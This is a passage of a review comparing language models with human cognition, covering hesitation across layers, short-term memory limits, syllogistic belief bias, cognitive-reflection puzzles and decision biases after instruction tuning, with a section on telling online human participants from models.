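Two more measures describe hesitation directly. If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer and Δ_L is its value at the last layer, then:

change of mind = min(0, Δ_L) − m when m is below 0, and 0 otherwise

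Time to decision is the first layer from which Δ stays at or above zero through the last layer. If Δ is −1, −2, −0.5, 1 and 3 across a model's five layers, its change of mind is 2 and its time to decision is layer 4. The name "change of mind" is slightly misleading, because a model whose Δ rose from −2 to −0.5 would score 1.5 even though it still ended on Chicago.

### Tempting answers in the middle layers

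The revised version of the paper, from May 2025, first looked at models alone. Hu and colleagues ran 18 language models from six families, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters, on questions with and without a tempting wrong answer. For 42 of the 62 capitals, such as Springfield, the tempting answer was a larger city. Six of the 19 animals were untypical of their category, such as the whale, which is easy to mistake for a fish. In 40 sentences about professions, a cue either agreed with the usual gender of the job or went against it, as in "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother." In 48 of the 192 syllogisms, the logically correct verdict conflicted with what people believe about the world, a conflict known to mislead people.

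Both measures were generally higher when there was a tempting answer, except that change of mind did not follow this pattern for professions or syllogisms. In the syllogisms, the "tempting" answer is whichever of "valid" and "invalid" is wrong, so a general bias in the early layers towards one of those words could hide any effect of belief.

On questions about capitals with a rival city, the small GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B switched from the wrong city to the right one, and the large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right city throughout. Mid-sized models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores, but this was also true on questions with no tempting wrong answer, so some of their switching has nothing to do with competition between answers.

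The first version of the paper tested only three language models, the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, and found the switch from wrong to right in all of them. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that the pattern was not an artefact of model size. But in the revision they tested 18 models, and the pattern's dependence on size became one of their main findings. They also added the 20 capitals without a strong rival, which gave that task a comparison condition.

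The results so far describe only models. Hu and colleagues collected human answers only for the 42 capitals with a rival and had no human data on the professions, so the finding is that models switch where psychologists would expect people to hesitate.

### Predicting what people do

The second part tested whether the layer measures predict human behaviour better than the model's output does. In the first version, the baseline regression contained the final layer's uncertainty, rank, log probability and relative confidence, and all their interactions. Hu and colleagues then added one layer measure at a time and checked whether the fit improved more than adding a predictor would improve it by chance. The revision added a second baseline taken from the middle layer, because a single intermediate layer might predict behaviour as well as measures taken across all the layers.

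For the recall task, 56 Americans typed the capitals while a program logged every key press. The logs gave accuracy, response time, the number of backspaces, and the delay before a person began their final answer. Another 41 people pressed a key to choose between the right city and its rival, and the models' prompt likewise named both cities. The table gives the layer measures that helped most with Llama-2 7B. In a single test, a statistic above about 3.8 would be significant.

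| Task | Human measure | Layer measure | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Accuracy | Area under the rank curve | 43.5 |
| Recall | Backspaces | Layer with the highest boost | 21.5 |
| Choice of two | Accuracy | Layer with the biggest rise in relative confidence | 25.3 |
| Choice of two | Response time | Layer with the highest boost | 13.0 |

All four results remained significant after correction for the paper's 1,010 comparisons. Hu and colleagues had predicted the difference between the tasks. They expected confidence in the right answer to matter most when people recall a capital, because people have to find it among everything they know. Relative confidence and boost should matter more when people choose between two cities, because they only have to compare the two. The larger Llama-2 models generally showed the same pattern.

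The animal task used existing data from 108 people, who moved a cursor from the bottom of the screen to one of two categories in the top corners. If someone is drawn to "fish" before choosing "mammal", the path should bend towards "fish" on the way. The researchers measured the area between the path and a straight line, the path's greatest deviation from that line, the number of times it changed direction sideways and the moment of greatest acceleration, along with accuracy and response time. Many of the layer measures improved the predictions, but the largest gains were for response time and the moment of acceleration. If the layers were tracking attraction to the wrong answer, one would expect the largest gains to be for the bend in the path, which is the closest human counterpart to an early lead for that answer. The Llama-2 models also showed less competition between categories than they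 had between cities.

Hu and colleagues describe the remaining two studies as more exploratory. One used the syllogisms, half of them made of invented words ("Some pand are ing"), with accuracy and response times from an earlier experiment. The other tested two small vision Transformers on 17 sets of distorted or restyled pictures, which people had sorted into 16 categories such as chairs and dogs. The pictures had no particular tempting answer, so the researchers could measure only uncertainty and confidence. They report that the layer measures were useful in both studies. Across the revised experiments, larger models did not always predict people better.

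The size of these improvements is uncertain, mainly because there were few items. A layer measure has the same value for everyone who answers a given question, so the recall study had only 42 values to compare with about 2,350 responses. In the first version, the regressions for the capitals and animals allowed for some people being slower than others, but not for some questions being slow for unrelated reasons. If most Americans have never learned the capital of Vermont, each of their slow answers counts as separate evidence for any layer measure that happens to be extreme on that question. Response time in the recall task also includes typing, which takes longer for long names. The animal study is the most affected by the small number of items, because the final-layer measures and their interactions can have 16 coefficients and there were only 19 animals. The syllogism regressions did allow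 for differences between items.

### The same process or the same difficulties

In the May version of *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu and colleagues concluded that the same properties of an input may help or hinder both models and people, and that models could "potentially" serve as explicit models of human processing. The NeurIPS abstract omits "potentially", which makes the second claim stronger than the evidence supports. People and models have both come across Chicago far more often than Springfield. That alone could slow a person's recall and delay the right answer in a model, even if the two retrieve facts in entirely different ways. A person can also stop as soon as the answer is clear, while these models run every layer on every question.

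The contrast between recall and choice is the best evidence for a closer match, because general difficulty would not explain why different measures do best in different tasks. But this evidence depends on which measures ranked highest, and a ranking of many correlated measures over 42 items could easily change with new questions.

A related idea has since worked in vision. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) used a network trained to work out depth and camera positions from several photographs of a scene. In the task, two images show the same object from different angles, and the solver has to pick out a third image that shows a different object. The researchers recorded the earliest of the network's 24 layers from which the correct choice stayed stable, a close equivalent of decision time. This layer predicted people's reaction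 times in a dataset of about 25,000 trials, although the network had no training on the task. The network's final confidence also predicted human accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 across the averages of 30 groups of trials.

Results for reading are more mixed. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that early layers best match fast measures, such as the first look at a word, while later layers match slower ones, including the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. This would be expected if layers corresponded to time. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* notes that the study picked the best layer for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. It also notes that the same group later found the reverse order in sentences with difficult grammar. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) adds that the best-matching depth can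 depend on the method used to extract information from a layer, partly because some information is easier for one method to extract.

*The Depth of a Prediction* itself comes closest to a replication on new material. It covers 81,957 words from eight sets of English reading data, and calculates a word's surprisal s at each of a model's L layers. The resolution depth of the word is the average position of the changes in surprisal, weighted by their size:

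D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, with vᵢ = (i − ½) / L

If all the change happens in the first of four layers, D is 0.125, and if it all happens in the last, D is 0.875. In data pooled from ten models, words with a higher D took longer to read than equally surprising words with a lower D. This effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and it did not appear in untrained networks, so it depends on something the models learned and on the order in which they compute it.

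The gain was also only about 2 per cent of the gain from surprisal, and it was very uneven, coming from one set of reading data for GPT-2 and from another for the Pythia models. When the researchers treated the eight sets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was not distinguishable from zero, though it was still reliably larger than with shuffled layers. Two measures much like those of Hu and colleagues, the layer with the biggest drop in surprisal and the layer from which the top-ranked word stays the same, added nothing. Average surprisal across the layers, which resembles their area measures, did help. Measures that use a single layer therefore look less dependable than those that use the whole curve, even though single-layer measures had done best when people chose between two cities.

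Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison of the order of processing. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path as the human brain* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with brain signals from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. It reports that the order of a model's layers comes to match the order of the brain's responses as models get larger and have more context. Larger models therefore look more human-like on this measure, but not consistently on those used by Hu and colleagues.

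All of these results are correlations. Shah and colleagues argue that researchers must intervene on a mechanism inside a model to find out whether it contributes to the model's human-like behaviour. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) does this for a task modelled on the Stroop test, in which a word's familiar meaning interferes with the required response. The prompt gives a word a new definition and then asks about it. In all 11 model settings tested, the word's familiar associations still drew probability away from the new answer.

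The researchers then copied internal vectors from a run without the conflict into a run with it, in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They used items in which the familiar association was an opposite. Copying the vectors at three words (the one being defined, its new meaning and the later question word) removed nearly all of the interference. When the vector for the new meaning came from a different item, support for the familiar answer still fell, but so did support for the correct answer, and the interference returned. In these models, then, overcoming the familiar answer depends on maintaining support for the correct answer as well as weakening the familiar one. The experiment identifies a cause of the models' errors, but it cannot show that human hesitation has the same cause.

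## Limits of short-term memory

Most adults can repeat about seven random digits after seeing or hearing them once. The longest sequence a person can repeat is called their digit span, and the psychologist George Miller gave its range in 1956 as seven plus or minus two. People show two more patterns when they recall lists of words. They recall the first and last words better than the middle ones, which gives a U-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against position, and they recall a smaller share of the list as it gets longer.

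Both list effects are clearest when people produce the words themselves. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology*, point out that the effects are weaker in recognition tests, where people only say whether an item was on the list. In these tests, the curve is flatter, and the effect of list length becomes small or disappears when researchers control for attention and for the delay before the test.

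A Transformer need not show any of this, because the list stays in its context, where the model can access it. For this reason, *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) objects to the usual way of testing models. Recurrent networks, an older design, have to compress everything they have read into a fixed-size record. Oh and Linzen recommend returning to them because they are more likely to forget the way people do.

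However, a language model that can access all of its input may still use some parts more than others. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and then measured the probability it gave to the right word for a gap in a later sentence. GPT-J did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list, so a system whose memory doesn't decay can still produce a U-shaped curve.

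### Ten tasks for people and models

Wang and colleagues compared 50 Americans with nine models on ten memory tasks. Participants repeated digits forwards and backwards, judged whether a letter matched one from a few steps earlier, said whether a word had already appeared, and kept track of which city each person lived in as some people moved. They also studied passages, stories, maps and crafting recipes, then answered questions about them or retold them after the material had disappeared.

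The digit task had two sequences at each length and stopped after two errors at the same length. A participant's span was the longest length at which they got both sequences right. People averaged 6.88 digits. All nine models recalled 20, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Wang and colleagues describe the models' memory as near-perfect on all ten tasks, but their results include exceptions. Llama 3 8B could recall only about 9 digits in reverse order and did worse than people on the crafting recipes. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored zero on the letter-matching task, but 85 per cent when it had to work from notes. A model that could not remember any letters would not improve when it had less to look at, so the zero probably reflects how it gave its answers.

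The researchers then tried to make the models more forgetful. Telling them to simulate a human participant had almost no effect on digit span. Adding a reminder that people have limited memory and make mistakes lowered the span of four models, all versions of Qwen3. One fell to 4.34 digits, well below the human average. GPT-5.4's results became more like people's after it read the complete records of five participants on the same task. Records from a different memory task helped little, so it had apparently copied the results it saw without learning anything general about human forgetting.

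In the most effective method, the model read the material once and could save up to four labelled notes, a limit based on a common estimate that people can hold about four "chunks" in mind. The researchers then restarted the model with only the notes and the question. The table gives average digit spans for some of the models, for comparison with the human span of 6.88.

| Model | Plain instructions | Reminder of human limits | Four notes |
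|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning version) | 20 | 12.6 | 7 |
| Qwen3 30B (reasoning version) | 20 | 4.3 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The instructions called for groups of no more than three items, so four notes should have held at most 12 digits. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 must have stored more, which was possible because the program limited the number of notes but not their length. These two models, the strongest in the study, were the least affected by the limit.

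The last row shows a weakness in the measure of human-likeness, which is based on the distance between model and human scores. With notes, Llama 3 8B could not repeat any sequence, yet its human-likeness on this task rose from 0.32 to 0.68, because its score of 0 was closer to the human score of 6.88 than its score of 20 without notes. Across all ten tasks, the notes raised average human-likeness by 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B. All three had started between 0.60 and 0.63.

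### Similar spans, different mistakes

Digit span gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Someone who gets one digit of eight wrong and someone who forgets the last three have both failed at eight, and both may end up with a span of seven. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at the wrong answers themselves, and calculated how often one wrong digit followed another:

P(digit *i* is wrong | digit *i* − 1 is wrong)

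The result was 71 per cent for people, 56 per cent for models reminded of human limits and 94 per cent for models with notes.

Models that had only been reminded tended to write out the whole sequence and change one or two digits in the middle. Of their wrong answers, 87 per cent had the right number of digits, compared with 55 per cent of people's. It looks as if these models still had access to the sequence and inserted mistakes because they had been prompted to behave like humans. The models with notes often stopped early, for example giving 3 1 0 3 4 for 3 1 0 3 4 1 3 1. Once an answer breaks off, every later digit is missing, which would explain the 94 per cent. People's errors clustered together more than those of the reminded models, but people recovered from errors more often than the models with notes.

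So a model can match the human span and still fail in a way that few people do. The exact percentages are less certain than this general point. Five of the nine models still recalled all 20 digits after the reminder, so the 56 per cent comes almost entirely from the four Qwen3 models. Some of those four failed on sequences of 13 digits or more, while most people failed at seven or eight, and sequence length could affect how errors cluster.

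### Interference without forgetting

Cao and colleagues reported a closer resemblance between models and people. They tested seven memory effects, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and described several as human-like.

Their best evidence concerns the fan effect. Participants here learn facts such as "The doctor is in the library" and then answer questions such as "Is the doctor in the library?" Half of the questions pair a person and a place from different facts, so the right answer is no. The "fan" of a person or place is the number of facts it appears in. People become slower and less accurate as the fan increases, because more facts compete for the same cue. With 32 facts to learn, GPT-4.1 answered 99.1 per cent of the questions correctly when each person and place appeared in one fact, and 91.5 per cent when each appeared in two.

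A larger experiment used invented names for objects and places, with fans of 1 to 20 and 980 pairs to study in each run. GPT-4.1 correctly recognized 97.0 per cent of the pairs it had seen at a fan of 1 and 98.8 per cent at a fan of 20. But it also wrongly accepted 16.9 per cent of the recombined pairs at a fan of 1 and 52.5 per cent at a fan of 20. Cao and colleagues used two human experiments for comparison. In one, false acceptances also rose, from 9 per cent at a fan of 1 to 22 per cent at a fan of 4, and correct recognition did not fall consistently. In the other, false acceptances rose from 3 to 7 per cent, but people also recognized fewer of the pairs they had studied.

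The numbers can help to choose between theories of memory. In ACT-R, a long-established computational model of human thinking, the strength of the link from a cue *j* to a fact *i* falls as the cue's fan increases:

S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

Here S is the maximum strength. Going from a fan of 1 to a fan of 20 lowers the link by ln 20, or about 3.0, so the evidence for facts that the participant really did study should weaken. Cao and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's evidence for each pair *q* as

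a(q) = log [P(old | q) / P(new | q)]

where "old" means that the pair was on the list. For studied pairs the average rose from 6.6 to 8.3, the opposite of what ACT-R predicts. For recombined pairs it climbed from −4.7 to about 0, the point at which the model is undecided. Global-matching theories, in which an item feels familiar to the extent that it resembles everything on the list added together, predict this second change. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to the data, which they plan to do next.

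The other matches are weaker. Recognition declined as the list grew from 32 to 40 facts. Cao and colleagues count this as human-like, but they also say that people show little or no such decline in well-controlled recognition tests, so it may be a difference between the models and people. GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4 per cent of unseen words that were closely related to the words on a list (such as "needle" after "thread" and "pin"), compared with 5.3 per cent of other unseen words. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B rejected all the related words. On lists of 12 words, all three models were perfect at every position, so a U-shaped curve could not appear.

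The conflict with Wang and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the tasks differ. To repeat digits, a model only has to copy a sequence that is still in its input, whereas to reject "Is the doctor in the bank?" it has to check that a long list mentioning both the doctor and the bank never pairs them. GPT-4.1 hardly ever failed to recognise a fact from the list, but it increasingly accepted facts that were not there as the input grew. Over the larger test, its false acceptances rose from 13 to 65 per cent, while its recognition of real pairs improved slightly.

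GPT-4.1 is also older than GPT-5.4, but age can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B repeated 20 digits without error in one study and showed the fan effect in the other. Even in Wang and colleagues' own word-recognition task, which ended at the third mistake, it averaged only 42 correct answers, compared with 34 for humans. The task seems to matter more than the model here, and a model can show human-like interference without a human-like limit on capacity.

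### Telling people from models

Some participants in online experiments may be programs, and these differences can help researchers identify them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two recruitment platforms and flagged 8 per cent of 50 participants on Prolific as using language models, compared with 83.7 per cent of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers used to screen out programs with challenges that only people could solve easily, but models can now solve many of these challenges.

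An alternative way to detect a language model is to look for performance that is too good for a human. *Bot or Human?* (2023) included memorization among its proposed tests, and its ten human participants succeeded at it only 6 per cent of the time. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, base their test on the limits of working memory. They used a standard serial recall task, in which participants repeat a list in order, and analysed the answers with cognitive models, which are mathematical accounts of how people perform such a task. This method distinguished online participants from language models, even those instructed to imitate human memory limits.

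A cut-off on the score would be easier to evade, because some models lower their scores when asked. Wang and colleagues' digit sequences suggest that the order and type of errors are harder to fake. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, tested this more broadly with 30 short tasks, 97 people and 150 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For digit span, they recorded accuracy at the beginning, middle and end of the sequence, how often digits changed places, and how often the answer included a digit that was not in the sequence.

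On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. A classifier given only the scores on these tasks ranked a random person as more human than a random agent about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. A classifier given the patterns of behaviour did so 88 per cent of the time. Part of this advantage may come from having several measurements per task instead of one. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company with an interest in such tests succeeding.

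Training on human behaviour makes detection harder. Rmus and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, on three decision tasks that they could convert to text. Their classifier labelled 44 per cent of its runs human, compared with at most 20 per cent for the ordinary agents. None of the tasks tested memory span, so the figure doesn't show how Centaur would do on serial recall. Models trained to reproduce people's patterns on one task were labelled human even more often on that task, but most of that gain disappeared on other tasks. A researcher who keeps changing the test would therefore have some advantage over someone training a model to pass it.

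Making such a test stricter would catch more models but also exclude more people. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of models and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of people. Among 1,000 participants of whom 8 per cent are models, it would remove 72 models and 92 people, and about 1 per cent of those remaining would be models. If 83.7 per cent were models, it would remove 753 models and only 16 people, but 36 per cent of the remaining participants would still be models.

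A memory test is more likely to misclassify people as machines if they have exceptional memories or write the digits down, so the people it excludes would not be a random selection. It also does not detect people who take the test honestly and later paste the survey's harder questions into a chatbot.

### Simulated users and students

Other researchers want models to forget more. Developers increasingly train or evaluate AI assistants by having them talk to language models that simulate users. Trainee teachers and counsellors can also practise on simulated students and patients. A simulated student who remembers every sentence will make a confusing lesson look as good as a clear one, and an assistant trained on such students may learn to overestimate how much real students remember.

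Wang and colleagues tested their forgetful models on a problem of this kind. They generated ten fictional biographies, each with ten multiple-choice questions, and wrote four versions of every biography: one at a middle-school reading level, one with harder vocabulary and sentences, one that stated each important fact twice, and one with added irrelevant details. One hundred people each read one version for three minutes and then answered the questions without the text. Each model predicted that people would better remember whichever of two documents it scored higher on.

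With plain instructions, a model answers nearly everything correctly whichever version it reads, so its answers give almost no information about which version is easier. Llama 3 8B with the four notes did best, agreeing with people on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 47 per cent under plain instructions and 50 per cent for guessing. Other models did not improve consistently.

The experiment was small for such a fine comparison. With 100 readers spread over 40 documents, each document had only two or three, so the human ranking is very noisy, and even a perfect simulator would have disagreed with it on many pairs. The researchers also drew the pairs from all 40 documents, so only about one pair in 13 would have contained two versions of the same biography, the comparison a teacher choosing between versions would need. When Wang and colleagues averaged the results for each of the four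 versions, Llama's order of difficulty still differed from people's.

A model may not need to be forgetful to choose between texts. Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, found that models' ratings of how memorable sentences were predicted what people later remembered. A model can make such predictions with the whole text in view. Simulating a student in a long tutoring conversation is harder, because the model must also behave as though it has forgotten what a real student would, and ask about it again.

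## Errors in logic and judgement

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
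- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.

The conclusion about roses is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow things other than flowers to need water. An argument of the same form would prove that mice are insects because insects and mice both need oxygen. The argument about whales is valid even though its conclusion is false, because whales would have to walk if both premises were true.

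People accept arguments like the one about roses too often and arguments like the one about whales too rarely, a pattern psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. They showed a weaker tendency to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Belief bias is one kind of content effect, in which performance changes with a problem's subject matter even though its logical form stays the same.

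### Belief bias in earlier models

For *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote new problems and gave them to both people and models. The revised paper covers several models, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, people and all the models were more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer. People and most of the models also showed the imbalance that Evans and his co-authors found, a stronger bias towards accepting believable conclusions than towards rejecting unbelievable ones. Even among problems of the same kind, models tended to get wrong the ones that people got wrong, and they were less confident on those that took people longer.

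The match was looser on the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and a rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They have to choose the cards that could show the rule is false. The right choice is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but people tend to choose D and 3, the two cards the rule mentions. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age.

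Models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally beat the human participants, most of whom performed no better than chance. But their mistakes were different. They chose the two matching cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card like the F, which is irrelevant to the rule. However, Lampinen and colleagues had adjusted each answer's probability for how likely the model was to give that answer anyway. Without this adjustment, some models' errors looked more human.

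### Syllogisms compared type by type

Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used unrelated terms such as hunters, analysts and swimmers to keep beliefs about the content from affecting the answers. Each premise can use "all", "some", "no" or "some are not", and can put its two terms in either order, which gives 64 types of syllogism. A conclusion follows from the premises in 27 of them, and the right answer for the other 37 is "nothing follows". The human data came from an existing experiment in which 139 people chose among nine answers for every type. The researchers gave 30 versions of each type to four sizes of PaLM 2.

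On the 27 types with a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75 per cent of the time. The types that PaLM 2 found hard were also hard for people, though the larger models solved several that most people get wrong. One type defeated nearly everyone:

- No artists are bakers. All bakers are chemists.

Given that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists, most people conclude that no artists are chemists. This does not follow, because an artist could be a chemist without being a baker. The valid conclusion is that some chemists, namely the bakers (assuming there are any), are not artists. Only 3 per cent of human answers gave this conclusion.

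When people find a syllogism hard, their wrong answers are usually scattered. Eisape and colleagues use the term fallacy for the exceptions, where most people give the same wrong answer. To find fallacies, they calculated the entropy of the answers to each type of syllogism, which is low when answers agree, and looked for types with both low entropy and low accuracy. The three strongest human fallacies also stood out in PaLM 2. Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones, and their overall pattern was also closer to the human one.

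Meta's Llama 2 models had about the same overall accuracy as people but struggled with some types that people find easy, such as "some A are B, all B are C". Comparing only total scores would have made them look more like people than the PaLM 2 models. The PaLM 2 models resembled people on fewer than half of the 64 types, because they almost never answered "nothing follows" and scored close to zero on the 37 types where it was correct. People also avoid that answer, but much less.

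### Newer models on the same tests

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, made from 40 originals by swapping the premises, replacing the content with invented words, or both. They measured belief bias as a difference in accuracy:

bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6 per cent of the answers right and had a bias of 0.9 percentage points. The bias was 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all 14 models, the bias averaged 10.8 points and was largest, at 46.9, for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

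The larger figures are unreliable because the "agree" group has a much higher share of invalid problems than the "conflict" group. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of invented words as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agree" problems are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 "conflict" problems. A program that rejected every argument would therefore score 78 per cent on the "agree" group and 26 per cent on the "conflict" group, an apparent belief bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16 per cent of the valid arguments, and this general tendency to reject arguments would alone produce about 43 of its 47 points. The small figures for the best models are more reliable, since a model that makes almost no errors cannot have much bias in its accuracy. It could still write more reasoning tokens when logic and belief conflict, much as adults who make no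 mistakes with digits still show the distance effect in their response times.

Small models may still have a real content effect. The 2026 round of SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, included a task that rewarded systems for judging syllogisms accurately and being unaffected by believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), by one of the competing teams, reports a high content effect in a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters. It also warns that the competition's measure may not reliably separate such effects from noise.

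Reasoning models can now differ from people by applying formal logic too strictly. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 problems, including many on which textbook logic and everyday judgement disagree. Classical logic treats any "if" statement with a false first part as true, so "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from the fact that 2 + 2 does not equal 5. Few people would accept this, but the four reasoning models nearly always did. When the instructions asked for everyday judgement, the two GPT-OSS models still gave the formal-logic answer about as often as the common-sense one. Several ordinary models, prompted to reason step by step, came closer to everyday judgement. The study had no human participants. Its everyday answers come from research in logic and linguistics and from the researchers'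 own labels, so it measures agreement with experts' views of how people reason.

Other human-like biases have lasted longer. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence weakens it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. In 95 per cent of cases, GPT-5-mini recognized that the evidence weakened the conclusion, but it gave the correct revised answer in only 20 per cent. Extended reasoning suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini beat a human control group on a Wason-type task in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. Yet the models' estimates of word frequency still showed signs of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

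### Intuitive answers across generations of models

The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new problems of this kind and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. One problem describes a bat colony that doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and asks when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The researchers counted tempting errors separately from other errors, and the last column of the table is derived from their figures.

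| | Correct | Tempting error | Tempting errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Curie) | 15% | 21% | 25% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 89% |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, and gave the tempting wrong answer less than 5 per cent of the time. Later GPT-3 models gave the tempting answer more often than people did, and the ChatGPT models mostly avoided it. No generation matched the human mixture of right and tempting answers. The same sequence appeared with questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). Davinci-003 missed the mistake in these questions 72 per cent of the time, while ChatGPT-4 spotted it 88 per cent of the time.

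When Hagendorff and colleagues told the ChatGPT models to give only the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 per cent. Writing out their working therefore does not seem to be the main reason these models avoided the traps. Davinci-003 went from 12 to 92 per cent correct after seeing seven solved problems like the one about bats. The right answer to these problems is always the total time minus one unit, so a model can learn to give it without reflection. People who have seen the bat and ball problem before may do something similar.

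In the Linda problem, participants read about a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They then decide whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the more detailed description, although it cannot be the more probable one:

P(teller and feminist) = P(teller) × P(feminist | teller) ≤ P(teller)

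*Do Large Language Models reason like us?* tested about a dozen models, mostly from OpenAI, on new versions of this problem and the Cognitive Reflection Test. It describes the same three stages, from senseless answers through human-like errors to correct answers in ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions people found hardest were not always the hardest for models. When ChatGPT and GPT-4 were retested a few months later, their results had changed and had not always improved.

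*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that several studies found human-like biases mostly gone from the newest models, possibly because test items had leaked into the training data. Familiarity with a puzzle can also cause mistakes. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist activist. The added detail gives away the answer, and the paper uses a response from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to illustrate how the well-known original can interfere with answering such a trivial version.

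### Decision biases after instruction tuning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Many also use human ratings of its answers. This extra training makes models more useful, but *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it can also make them more prone to human-like biases.

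One of these is the certainty effect. Offered either $3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, most people take the certain money. When both chances are divided by four, to 25 per cent for $3,000 and 20 per cent for $4,000, most people prefer the $4,000 option. Dividing both chances by the same number should not change which option is better. Itzhak and colleagues measured the effect as the share of choices for the $3,000 option when it was certain minus the share when it was not. For belief bias, they compared accuracy on arguments whose content supported the right answer with accuracy on arguments about invented objects. The table shows these scores before and after tuning.

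| | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → davinci-003 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.65 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

A third bias is the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to choose the product it most resembles. Tuning strengthened this bias in some cases, but in others it had little effect or pushed the model the opposite way.

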